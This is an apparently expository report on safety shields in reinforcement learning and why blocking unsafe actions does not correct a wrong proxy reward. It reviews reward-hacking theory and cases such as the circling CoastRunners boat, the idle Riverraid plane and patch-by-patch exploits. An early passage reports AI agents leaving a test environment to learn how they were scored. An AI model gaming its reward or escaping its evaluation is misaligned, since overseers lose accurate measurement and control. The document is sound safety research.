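Maximising reward concentrates an agent's behaviour, but not necessarily on the places where the model is wrong. Suppose 20 routes have all passed 100 clean trials, but one has a true collision risk of 0.02 per trip and the others have none. An agent that picks routes at random would use the dangerous one about 10 times in 200 trips, with an 18 per cent chance of at least one collision. If that route earns the highest reward, a reward-maximising agent takes it every time and the chance rises to 98 per cent. If any other route does, the chance is zero.

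There are still reasons to expect an overlap. Dangerous routes are often quick, like the aisle that saves time by running straight through a busy area. An agent whose reward omits collisions also has no reason to stop after an accident. At a risk of 0.02 per crossing, the first collision comes after 50 crossings on average. An agent with a large enough penalty would learn from a few collisions, whereas one without any penalty would keep crossing and cause an average of four collisions in 200 crossings.

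An agent may also find weaknesses that no designer thought to test. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents had left a test environment, apparently to learn how they were scored.

### Shields that plan for a range of probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from June 2026, replaces each estimated probability with an interval. The resulting model is a *robust MDP*, in which every state $s$ and action $a$ has a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions over next states. The shield assumes that an adversary picks the worst distribution in the set. The lowest risk achievable from a state that is not unsafe becomes

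$$
V(s) = \min_a \; \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,V(s') ,
$$

with $V(s)=1$ in unsafe states as before. The shield then uses violation budgets, with the worst case in place of a known probability.

The method computes two-sided intervals from samples. These are slightly wider than the one-sided bound above, so 100 clean trials give a range from 0 to 0.036. If the limit on total risk is 0.1, a shield that uses 0.036 as the risk of each crossing lets the robot cross twice with certainty and a third time only with some probability. A shield that uses the point estimate of 0 sets no limit on crossings. If the true risk is 0.02, 20 crossings have a total risk of 33 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for two.

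A model contains many probabilities, and their intervals must all contain the true values at once. If each of $\psi$ intervals has a chance $\tau$ of missing its true value, the chance that at least one misses is at most $\psi\tau$. To be 95 per cent sure that all 1,000 intervals in a model are correct, each can have only a 1 in 20,000 chance of being wrong. Showing that one risk is below 0.01 then takes about 1,050 trials without a failure, instead of 299. The number of trials needed per action grows slowly with the size of the model, but every action in every state needs its own trials.

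The resulting "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee involves two probabilities. With 95 per cent confidence, the true environment lies within the intervals. If it does, the risk of a violation stays within the limit for every policy the shield permits. This is useful when the reward is wrong, because the confidence applies to the model and doesn't depend on which policy the agent learns. In the remaining 5 per cent of cases, some interval excludes the true value, and a reward that favours the affected action can again make the error much more harmful.

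Sampling alone can't prove that a transition is impossible, however many trials pass without it. The method therefore needs either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability $p_{\min}$ that every possible transition has. If an action has led to the same next state in every trial, it takes 368 trials to rule out any other outcome with a probability of at least 0.01. Ruling out a brake failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per stop takes about 369,000. Few teams will run that many tests, and if a team assumes a larger $p_{\min}$ to save time, the shield may treat the failure as impossible.

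The experiments compared robust shields with a shield based on point estimates and one built from the true probabilities. They covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level throughout. The shield based on point estimates often failed to meet it with small and medium samples, although its agents frequently earned high rewards. With few samples, the robust shields were very cautious and their agents earned lower rewards, and in one Pacman version the intervals were too wide to compute a shield at all. As the number of samples grew, the rewards approached those achieved with the shield built from the true probabilities.

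The measured safety levels are rough because each comes from only 45 evaluation episodes, 15 in each of three training runs. Even if none of the 45 had a violation, the upper bound on the risk would be 6.4 per cent. The proof is therefore better evidence for the robust shields than the measurements are. The other shield's repeated failures are informative even without a proof. All the samples came from a simulator that could start from any state, but on a real robot someone would have to collect them before the shield existed.

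### Shields that learn along with the agent

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) addresses that problem by collecting the data during training. At the start, the shield has information about which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The program counts the transitions that occur as the agent acts, and every 1,000 episodes it re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield.

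Of the several estimators tested, one produces PAC intervals, and another produces intervals that narrow faster but have no finite-sample guarantee. The default shield uses the second kind and assumes the worst case. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, this shield blocks the action, whereas an "optimistic" shield would allow it.

A third estimator gives a point estimate but starts from imaginary observations. With the paper's settings and two possible outcomes, it puts the collision probability at 7.6 per cent instead of 0 after 100 trials without a collision. This is more cautious than the upper bound of 3 per cent, so a point estimate is not always too optimistic. In a task where an ant has to get past a predator, the agent with this estimator hardly ever left the area around its starting point.

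A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe, because it blocks actions whose safety is unknown as well as those known to be dangerous. In the paper, the agent can therefore explore outside the shield, picking a random action from the full set in 5 per cent of steps. An episode of 100 steps has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one such step. This breaks the condition that every action must pass through the shield, though the reward has no influence on which random action the agent tries. When exploration was restricted to allowed actions, some tasks were unaffected, but in two others the agent missed better routes.

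In most of the five test environments, the learned adaptive shield led to about as many violations as a shield given the true probabilities. In two environments, the unshielded agent was much less safe than the shielded one because frequent positive rewards outweighed even a strong penalty for violations.

An aircraft task shows how reward can affect model error. The agent has to keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. Although the adaptive shield planned for the worst case, it allowed slightly riskier and better-rewarded behaviour than the shield with the true model. According to the paper, the agent visits profitable states more often, so the intervals there become narrower and those states look safer than rarely visited ones. The shield can then keep the agent on an imperfect route even though a safer, unexplored one exists. In the default configuration, 8.3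 per cent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe.

The reward influences an adaptive shield even though the shield's calculation never uses its value. The reward determines where the agent goes, which determines what data the shield has. Unlike in the shortcut example, frequent visits here reduce the model's error, but they can also make a known moderate risk look preferable to an unknown one. An agent with a wrong reward would collect its data in the wrong places, and some of that data would come from violations.

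Updating the shield more often didn't reliably help. With updates every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the share of unsafe episodes in the aircraft task rose from 7.0 to 12.9 per cent. In another task, where the agent flies near a gravity well, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 8.2 per cent to zero, but the average reward dropped from 12.92 to −2.32. How far the shield looks ahead also mattered. In a task with two roads, each 100 steps long, shields that looked at most 75 steps ahead let the agent choose the more rewarding road, and 40.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe. When the shield looked 100 or more steps ahead, no episodes were unsafe.

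The method still assumes a finite set of states, a complete list of possible transitions, correct labels and an environment that doesn't change.

### Certified safe sets for linear MDPs

Counting works only if the agent visits the same state many times. With continuous positions and speeds it may never visit exactly the same state twice. Hashimoto and colleagues, in a paper from April 2026, instead assume a *linear MDP*, in which the transition probabilities have the form

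$$
P(B \mid x,u) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{d} \phi_\ell(x,u)\,\nu_\ell(B) .
$$

Here $P(B \mid x,u)$ is the probability of moving from state $x$ into a set of states $B$ after action $u$. The designers know the features $\phi_\ell$, such as functions of speed and distance, but must learn the quantities $\nu_\ell$ from data. Because these quantities are the same in every state, a trial at one position also gives information about other positions.

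The aim is to find a set of states from which some way of acting keeps the system inside the set for $N$ steps with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. For each action, the method estimates the probability of staying safe and subtracts a margin:

$$
\ell(x,u) = \hat\theta^\top \phi(x,u) - \beta\,\sigma(x,u) .
$$

The first term is the estimate, and $\sigma(x,u)$ is large where there are few relevant data. The shield allows the action if $\ell(x,u) \ge 1-\varepsilon$. Suppose the estimate is 0.99, $\beta$ is 3 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. With $\sigma = 0.02$, $\ell(x,u)$ is 0.93 and the shield blocks the action. Once more data have reduced $\sigma$ to 0.01, $\ell(x,u)$ is 0.96 and the shield allows it. The shield therefore does not presume that a rarely tried action is safe, even if the action is profitable.

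The data used to find a safe set can't also certify it, because a search favours sets that look safe in its data, and some of them look safe by luck. Among 1,000 shortcuts with a true risk of 0.02, about 133 would have a clean record after 100 trials, and a search for clean records would select those. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one dataset to propose a set and a new, independent one to test it. A fixed procedure collects the test data, starting from fresh resets, and the learning agent never trains on them. This also keeps the proxy reward from influencing which data certify the shield. If engineers reuse the same data for repeated updates, Hashimoto and colleagues regard the result as a practical template without the formal guarantee.

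Before the guarantee can hold, the shield needs the right features, an initial set that is already safe, and the ability to collect independent data. The paper treats the linear MDP assumption as a compromise that makes the calculation possible, and doesn't claim that real machines are literally linear MDPs. If the features don't distinguish wet floors from dry ones, more data will only reduce the shield's uncertainty around an average of the two. The shield also works only inside its safe set. The permitted risk means the system can leave that set, and the procedure then ends the run or resets it, but a real robot may have no way to reset.

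### When the environment changes

A statistical guarantee holds only if the environment hasn't changed since the trials. Suppose a robot has crossed an aisle 1,000 times without a collision, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk per crossing at 0.003. Then a new tenant arrives and the true risk rises to 0.05. After another 100 crossings the robot has probably caused about five collisions, but the combined rate is only 5 in 1,100, or 0.0045, and the upper bound is still just below a limit of 0.01. The point estimate doesn't reach 0.01 until about 250 crossings after the change, when roughly 12 collisions have occurred.

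A model monitor that checks only whether each transition is possible wouldn't detect this change either, because collisions and safe crossings were both possible before the tenant moved in. Discarding old data would make the estimates respond faster, but they would be based on fewer trials, so the intervals would widen and the shield would restrict more actions.

Fulton and Platzer's method can handle a change between episodes, because every episode starts with the full set of candidate models. Within an episode, the basic algorithm never brings back a model it has removed. If the robot has ruled out the wet-floor model and someone then mops the corridor, the set no longer contains an accurate model and the proof doesn't apply.

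*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on justified speculative control. The August 2026 paper places it among methods that adapt to a changing environment, provided that designers know the equations for the environment's behaviour except for the values of some parameters. A wet floor meets this condition because it changes the deceleration $B$ in a known formula. A new lift that lets people into the corridor can't be represented by changing $B$, so someone has to notice the lift and add it to the model.

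## Why does blocking unsafe actions not correct a wrong reward?

Even a shield that never fails lets the delivery robot spend all day rolling in and out of the doorway. The shield limits which policies the robot can carry out, but the proxy reward still determines which of them scores best.

### The agent still faces an ordinary MDP

Alshiekh and colleagues treat a pre-shield as a change to the environment. They delete the unsafe actions from each state of the original MDP and leave the transition probabilities of the other actions unchanged. If the safety rule depends on the past, as the tank's valve rule does, each state also has to include the shield's own state, such as how long the valve has been open. The resulting *shielded MDP* still has the proxy reward.

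A post-shield leads to the same kind of problem. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* keeps all the agent's actions but gives each one the effect of the action that the filter actually carries out. If the agent picks $a$ in state $s$ and the filter executes $\phi(s,a)$, the transition probabilities and the proxy reward $\tilde R$ become

$$
P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad
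\tilde R_\phi(s,a) = \tilde R(s, \phi(s,a)).
$$

When the robot picks "north" and the shield makes it wait, the robot gets the reward for waiting.

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges behind a shield, because the shielded MDP is itself an ordinary MDP. This requires that the agent can observe the shield's state where that state matters, and that the rule for replacing actions stays fixed. An adaptive shield that changes every 1,000 episodes keeps the rule fixed only between updates.

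The result is good news if the reward is right, because it means that the shield doesn't disrupt learning. If the reward is wrong, it means that the shield doesn't disrupt learning the wrong thing either. Let $J_{\tilde R}(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the proxy reward, and $\Pi_\nabla$ the set of policies that use only allowed actions. An algorithm that finds the best policy in the shielded MDP finds

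$$
\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_\nabla} J_{\tilde R}(\pi),
$$

and the intended objective appears nowhere in this expression. Many algorithms that use neural networks have no convergence guarantee and might miss an exploit, but they might equally miss the behaviour the designers wanted.

### What the two behaviours are worth

In the original example, a round trip to the depot took twenty steps. To make honest work more attractive, suppose the depot is closer and a round trip takes only ten. One robot delivers a parcel every ten steps, and the other triggers the sensor every two steps without carrying anything. Both trigger it for the first time at step 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, their returns are

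$$
\begin{aligned}
J_{\tilde R}(\text{doorway}) &= 1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9^2} \approx 5.26,\\
J_{\tilde R}(\text{delivery}) &= 1 + 0.9^{10} + 0.9^{20} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.9^{10}} \approx 1.54.
\end{aligned}
$$

The doorway exploit scores 3.4 times as much as honest delivery. A discount factor closer to 1 raises this ratio, up to five. If the reward counted parcels instead of sensor firings, the exploit would score 0 and honest delivery would still score 1.54.

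Both policies belong to $\Pi_\nabla$, so the shield changes neither return, and the ranking stays wrong by the same margin. Learning a near-optimal policy doesn't help. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered MDP is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy. Honest delivery returns 3.7 less than the exploit, so it isn't near-optimal for any $\varepsilon$ below 3.7.

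### A permissive shield has to allow safe exploits

A shield that is strongly permissive in the sense of Heck and colleagues has to allow every exploit that meets the safety specification, so the doorway exploit is not the result of an oversight in the shield's construction. An allowed exploit yields the same reward as it would without a shield.

A stricter shield wouldn't necessarily help. The robot's shield models cells and people but not parcels, because parcels don't affect collisions. Rolling into the empty doorway is the same move with or without a parcel, and a real delivery requires rolling in and back out. A shield that uses only the positions of the robot and the people must therefore allow both moves or make delivery impossible. Leaving out features that don't affect collisions reduced the computation the shield needed, but it also removed the information that distinguishes a delivery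 from an exploit.

A shield with memory could count how often the robot has returned to the doorway since it last visited the depot. But Heck and colleagues prove a lemma that limits what such a shield can achieve. If a shield allows every policy in a set, it also allows any policy whose every finite history matches a history of some policy in the set.

Suppose the designers want to allow any finite number of returns to the doorway before the next trip to the depot, because the robot sometimes has to straighten a parcel. The shield must then also allow a robot that returns forever, because after any number of returns, its history so far matches that of a robot about to leave for the depot. "The robot eventually fetches another parcel" is a liveness property, not a safety rule. To block the exploit, the designers would have to set a fixed limit, such as three returns per parcel, which has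 nothing to do with collisions.

### When two rewards can't conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is impossible for a proxy to improve while the true reward gets worse. They call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies $\Pi$ if it contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$
J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').
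$$

Otherwise the two rewards are *unhackable* on $\Pi$. This can happen in two uninteresting ways. The rewards can be *equivalent*, meaning they rank all the policies in $\Pi$ identically, or one can be *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy in $\Pi$ the same return.

Their Theorem 1 covers stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. In any finite MDP, if $\Pi$ contains an open set of such policies, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on $\Pi$ are equivalent on $\Pi$. A set is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy with slightly different action probabilities. The set of all stationary policies contains an open set, and so does the set of policies within some $\varepsilon$ of the best proxy return, so ignoring low-scoring policies doesn't avoid the problem. The result in the paper's abstract is stronger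 than the theorem because it requires one of the two rewards to be constant, while the theorem also permits equivalent rewards, such as a proxy that doubles the true reward.

The proof relies on the fact that the return is linear in how often the agent does things:

$$
J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a),
$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Within an open set, small changes to the policy can shift these visit counts in every direction that the environment permits. Unless two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. For the delivery robot, spending slightly more time at the door and slightly less on trips to the depot raises the number of sensor firings and lowers the number of parcels delivered. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*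 (2026) derives Theorem 1 again as a special case of a more general result, which also covers agents that plan with a wrong model of the environment.

### Does the theorem hold behind a shield?

The theorem doesn't apply directly to $\Pi_\nabla$, the set of policies that a shield allows in the original MDP. The appendix by Skalse and colleagues shows that every policy in an open set takes every action with positive probability in every state. A policy in $\Pi_\nabla$ takes blocked actions with probability zero, so if the shield blocks even one action in one state, $\Pi_\nabla$ contains no open set.

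We can close this gap by applying the theorem to the filtered MDP instead, where the agent can choose any action in any state and the filter changes only what the action does. After removing the states that a shielded agent can never reach, the filtered MDP is an ordinary finite MDP, so Theorem 1 holds for its full set of stationary policies. If the proxy and the intended reward each rank some shielded policies above others, but their rankings differ, then they rank at least two safe policies in opposite orders.

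This rules out any general claim that shielding makes a wrong reward safe to optimise, but it doesn't show that a particular agent will exploit its reward. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and point out that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The two policies might both be mediocre ones that training never reaches. Or one might have a low proxy return and a high true return, in which case an agent that optimises the proxy is unlikely to find it.

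A later paper, *Correlated Proxies* (2024), argues that principled remedies are lacking because reward exploitation is hard to define in a way that captures realistic cases. It proposes a new definition that covers examples such as traffic control and blood glucose regulation. For a specific robot, comparing the returns of specific policies, as in the doorway calculation, is more informative than Theorem 1.

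### What a finite set of policies would require

Skalse and colleagues have a more hopeful result, Theorem 2, which states that for any finite set of policies and any reward function $R_1$, there is a non-trivial $R_2$ that is unhackable with respect to $R_1$ but not equivalent to it. The original version requires only that two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this isn't enough, and that the visit counts must not all lie on a single line. For example, if the set has just two policies, every non-trivial reward ranks one above the other, so any two such rewards are either equivalent or rank the policies in opposite orders.

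Even a two-policy set can be useful for a narrow purpose. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves unhackability for a set containing only a reference policy and the best policy for the repaired reward. The proof doesn't cover any other policy the agent might learn.

If a normal shield allows two actions in some state, the agent can mix them with any probability, so the set of allowed policies is infinite. To make the set finite, the shield would also have to forbid random choices. On a grid of 400 cells with five allowed actions in each, that would still leave more than $10^{279}$ deterministic policies, including both the doorway exploit and honest delivery.

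Theorem 2 also guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the designers' proxy may not be one. To make their proxy unhackable, a shield must remove at least one policy from every pair that the proxy and the intended reward rank in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 under the intended reward, but the proxy counts only the attic. Among the eight possible policies, the two rewards rank only one pair in opposite orders. The proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the intended reward for the latter is twice as high.

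Forbidding either of these policies would make the proxy unhackable. But neither is dangerous, so no safety specification would forbid them, and the designers would have to know the true reward to identify the pair. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing exploitation requires limiting either the set of policies or the optimisation. A shield limits the set of policies by excluding unsafe ones, but the proxy and the true reward can still rank equally safe policies differently.

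### Features missing from both the reward and the shield

The cleaning robot's proxy ignored two rooms. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens in general to things that people value but the proxy leaves out. In their model, the state of the world is a list $s$ of $L$ attributes. Human utility $U(s)$ increases with each attribute. So does a resource function $C(s)$, which can't exceed zero, so increasing one attribute eventually requires decreasing another. Each attribute $k$ has a lower bound $b_k$, and the proxy depends on only some of the attributes.

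They prove (Theorem 1) that if optimising the proxy converges to a final state $s^*$, then every attribute $k$ that the proxy omits ends at its lower bound, $s^*_k = b_k$. If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy rewards.

By Theorem 2, optimising any incomplete proxy can do arbitrarily large harm if and only if, for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact. Loosely, this condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Arbitrarily large harm means that, for any target $u$ and any omitted attribute $k$, optimisation eventually reduces utility to $u$ or less, provided that $b_k$ is low enough.

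In this model, a shield that protects an attribute raises that attribute's lower bound. The proof of Theorem 1 still works with the new bound. Attributes that the proxy omits fall to the shield's limit if the shield protects them, and to their original bounds if it doesn't. Theorem 2 still applies because it considers one omitted attribute at a time and holds the other bounds fixed. Raising those other bounds may change how low $b_k$ has to be, but it doesn't remove the problem.

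For example, suppose the delivery robot's speed, people's safety and quiet in the offices share 12 units of a resource. Each starts with 4 units and can't fall below 0. Utility is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, but the proxy rewards only speed.

| State | Speed | Safety | Quiet | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |
| After optimisation, no shield | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 |
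| After optimisation, shield keeps safety at 4 or more | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4.83 |

The shield prevents part of the loss, but people are still worse off than at the start, and quiet falls to zero with or without it. The shield can even make quiet disappear sooner. To reach a speed of 8, an unshielded robot could take 2 units each from safety and quiet, whereas the shielded robot must take all 4 from quiet. These results depend on the attributes competing for resources. If quiet uses no resources that speed needs, optimising speed gives the robot no reason to make noise.

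Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy equals human utility with those values held fixed, then any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in utility. To meet the first condition, a shield would have to protect everything the reward leaves out. They expect this to be difficult because the list is presumably long and unknown.

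### When blocking unsafe actions is enough

A shield does help the intended objective when only unsafe exploits would raise the proxy reward. In the clearest case, the proxy $\tilde R$ and the intended reward $R^*$ differ only for actions that the shield blocks. Each allowed policy then has the same return under both, so the best allowed policy for the proxy is also the best for the intended objective. The two rewards are equivalent within the shielded MDP, which is one of the exceptions in Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues. A reward that counts parcels correctly fits this case if collisions are the only harm it omits.

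Small differences elsewhere do limited damage. If the two rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every allowed action, each policy's return changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Optimising the proxy therefore loses at most

$$
\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}
$$

compared with the best allowed policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.2. A shield can therefore work well with a reward that is slightly wrong everywhere and badly wrong only where the shield blocks the agent.

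The delivery robot example shows how much the result depends on the remaining errors in the reward. Suppose the robot can also use a shorter route through a crowded corridor, where a round trip takes eight steps if it runs into people and twelve if it waits for them. The table gives the proxy return of each behaviour under three versions of the reward, none of which penalises collisions: the original door sensor, a partly repaired sensor that registers only 30 per cent of entries without a parcel, and a scanner that counts parcels correctly.

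| Behaviour | Does the shield allow it? | Door sensor | Partly repaired sensor | Parcel scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver by the quiet route | Yes | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Deliver through the corridor, hitting people | No | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Deliver through the corridor, waiting for people | Yes | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Roll in and out of the doorway | Yes | 5.26 | 1.58 | 0 |

With the parcel scanner, the unshielded robot hits people in the corridor. The shield blocks this, so the robot's best remaining option is to deliver by the quiet route, as the designers intended. With the original door sensor, the robot exploits the doorway with or without a shield.

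With the partly repaired sensor, the unshielded robot delivers parcels and hits people. Adding the shield stops the collisions, but the robot then switches to the doorway exploit, which gets the next-highest proxy reward, and stops delivering parcels. Designers who tested the robot only without a shield, perhaps in a simulator, would see the collisions but no sign that the sensor was still faulty.

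## What does reward exploitation inside a shield look like, and what reduces it?

The robot in the doorway earns its reward by repeatedly triggering one event. A shielded agent can also score well by doing nothing useful, damaging something that no rule mentions, or operating at the limit of what the rules allow. None of these behaviors has to involve a collision, so a collision shield may block none of them.

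### A boat that went round in circles

The best-known case of a repeated event is the agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which was trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The researchers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets and drove in a large circle, timed so that it hit each target just as it reappeared. Despite repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

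A shield that enforced the rule "never hit another boat", using an accurate model of how boats move, would have prevented the crashes. It would have prevented the fires only if collisions caused them, and OpenAI doesn't report whether they did. The shield would still have allowed the boat to go the wrong way or circle whenever no other boat was in its path, because neither breaks the rule.

The shield might still lower the score from circling, because a boat that has to avoid traffic takes longer to get round. If each circuit took 10 per cent longer and the score fell in proportion, the agent would still beat the human players by 9 per cent. If it took 25 per cent longer, the agent would score 4 per cent less than they did. The size of the delay depends on how busy the lagoon is, and nobody designs a collision shield to discourage circling. A rule against heading back along the course would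 stop the circling, because a boat that turns a full circle must face the wrong way at some point. But designers who thought of that rule would probably have noticed the flaw in the score already.

DeepMind (2020) explains the circling as the result of a *shaping reward*, a bonus for steps that usually lead towards the goal. Such bonuses make learning easier, but they can change which policy scores best unless they are *potential-based*. A potential-based bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ measures how promising a state is. Over an endless run, the bonuses add up to

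$$
\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0),
$$

because every term except the first cancels. The total is the same for every policy, so circling earns nothing extra. This only works if a separate reward pays for the real goal, such as finishing the race.

### Standing still

In the Atari game *Riverraid*, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that stops the plane at the beginning of the level while the simulator keeps running, so they collected a high reward without flying anywhere.

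A shield against crashes would not have intervened, since a plane that never moves is unlikely to hit anything. Most safety specifications allow an agent to do nothing. The car waiting forever on the slip road in the traffic simulation wouldn't violate a collision rule either. But not every idle agent is exploiting its reward. A robot that stays put because its shield blocks every useful route gets a low proxy reward, and its designers can see the problem in the score.

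### Harm that no rule mentions

In Pan and colleagues' pandemic simulation, the proxy reward counted infections and the severity of restrictions but left out political consequences. The larger models learned to impose strict restrictions early, before intensive care units showed signs of an outbreak. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but in the real world such a policy might cause public unrest. A shield that capped the number of intensive care patients would have allowed this policy, and might rarely have had to intervene.

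### Working at the limit

No published case seems to show an agent exploiting a wrong reward by operating at a shield's limit, so this example is invented. Suppose the delivery robot now has a parcel scanner, and its shield forbids occupied cells but allows the cells next to them. People dislike a robot rushing past at arm's length, but the reward doesn't account for their discomfort. If a round trip takes ten steps when the robot passes people closely and twelve when it keeps its distance, the returns are 1.54 and 1.39 respectively. The policy that maximizes this proxy reward therefore always passes as close as the shield permits.

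A probabilistic shield's risk threshold can determine this distance, as in the lava task of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. The closest experimental evidence comes from Heck and colleagues, whose greedy agent used up its whole risk allowance.

Errors in the shield are also more dangerous when the agent works at the limit. For example, the tank sensor that reads 2 litres too low does no harm until a reward for a full tank keeps the agent near the upper limit.

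### Forbidding one exploit after another

Designers who notice an exploit can add a rule against it. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, argues that a similar exploit often takes its place. If designers forbid the behaviour an optimiser ranks highest, the next-best behaviour may be a close variant that the rule doesn't cover. The article imagines an AI that aims to make people happy and plans to give them heroin. When its programmers penalise that, it turns to cocaine, then to researching new drugs, and later to paying humans to administer the heroin.

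Yudkowsky expects this pattern when the agent searches for anything that achieves its goal, it has too many options for people to check, and people can't state exactly which outcomes are good. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square leaves no other square that works almost the same way, and anyone can confirm this by checking all nine. Chess has far too many positions to check, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches because the rules define exactly what counts as winning.

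For a shielded agent, we can write down when patching may stop. Let $\Pi_n$ be the set of policies left after $n$ patches and $G$ the set of policies that the designers would accept. They can stop when

$$
\max_{\pi \in \Pi_n \cap G} J_{\tilde R}(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_n \setminus G} J_{\tilde R}(\pi),
$$

which means that the best acceptable policy outscores every bad one that remains. If there are finitely many policies, each patch removes at least one bad one, and the best acceptable policy stays available, the bad policies that score as well or better must eventually run out. How soon depends on how many there are and how many each patch removes.

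Suppose that the doorway robot spends one of the ten steps in a round trip loading a parcel, and that parcels slide off by themselves in the doorway. The discount factor is still 0.9.

| Latest rule | Best behaviour left | Proxy return | Return if only parcels counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Roll in and out of the doorway | 5.26 | 0 |
| At most three returns to the doorway per trip to the depot | Touch the depot without loading, then enter the doorway four times | 3.77 | 0 |
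| One entry per trip to the depot | Touch the depot without loading, then enter the doorway once | 1.63 | 0 |
| One entry per parcel loaded | Deliver parcels | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Three patches are enough here because the robot has few options. But the last rule requires the shield to track parcels. To write that rule, the designers had to describe a delivery precisely enough to reward it directly, and a correct reward would have made the patches unnecessary.

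The word "nearest" can also be misleading, because the agent switches to the behaviour with the next-highest proxy reward, which may not resemble the one the shield blocked. When the shield stopped the robot with the partly repaired sensor from hitting people, the robot switched to the doorway, a completely different exploit.

In a comment below the article, another researcher objects that nobody is likely to build a system that maximises something minus a list of bad solutions, because the approach looks "totally doomed". People do build shielded agents with proxy rewards, which come close to that design. The design makes sense for preventing collisions, which designers can define fairly exactly. The objection is much stronger when designers use the shield to repair the reward.

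Yudkowsky recommends limiting an AI to approved strategies instead of blacklisting bad ones. A pre-shield's list of allowed actions contains every action that isn't dangerous, including each step of the doorway exploit, so it isn't the kind of whitelist he recommends, though it may look like one.

### Patching in practice

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on training simulated cars and saw no catastrophic reward loopholes, such as cars driving in circles for points. Every team that told them how it had designed its reward had used trial and error. They suggest that this may explain the lack of such loopholes, because researchers would notice the behaviour and change the reward.

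This is some evidence that patching works, but only under the conditions where it was done. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the agent for longer once they have settled on a reward, so the final agent may find loopholes that earlier ones missed.

Knox and colleagues did find milder problems. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward included shaping, such as bonuses for overtaking, steering straight or staying near the centre of the lane. One paper penalised lane changes, which could discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. In a paper on a racing game, the cars failed to take the best line partly because their reward kept them in the middle of the track. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight papers with shaped rewards, and none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it left the best policy unchanged. A collision shield wouldn't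 correct any of this, since a car can avoid collisions and still drive badly.

Knox and colleagues also propose a test for loopholes, in which someone takes a run that contains undesirable behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the original run scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. The comparison of 5.26 with 1.54 for the doorway robot is a test of this kind. The test requires no training, but someone has to think of the undesirable behaviour first.

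### How exploitation grows with the agent's abilities

Yudkowsky predicts in his article that old patches will stop working once an agent can find new options. In 2022, Pan and colleagues studied a related question by varying their agents' capabilities while keeping the same incorrect rewards.

Pan and colleagues varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger models tended to get more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell abruptly at a particular model size, and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. In the merging task, for example, only the larger models kept the car on the slip road. Pan and colleagues call these changes *phase transitions*.

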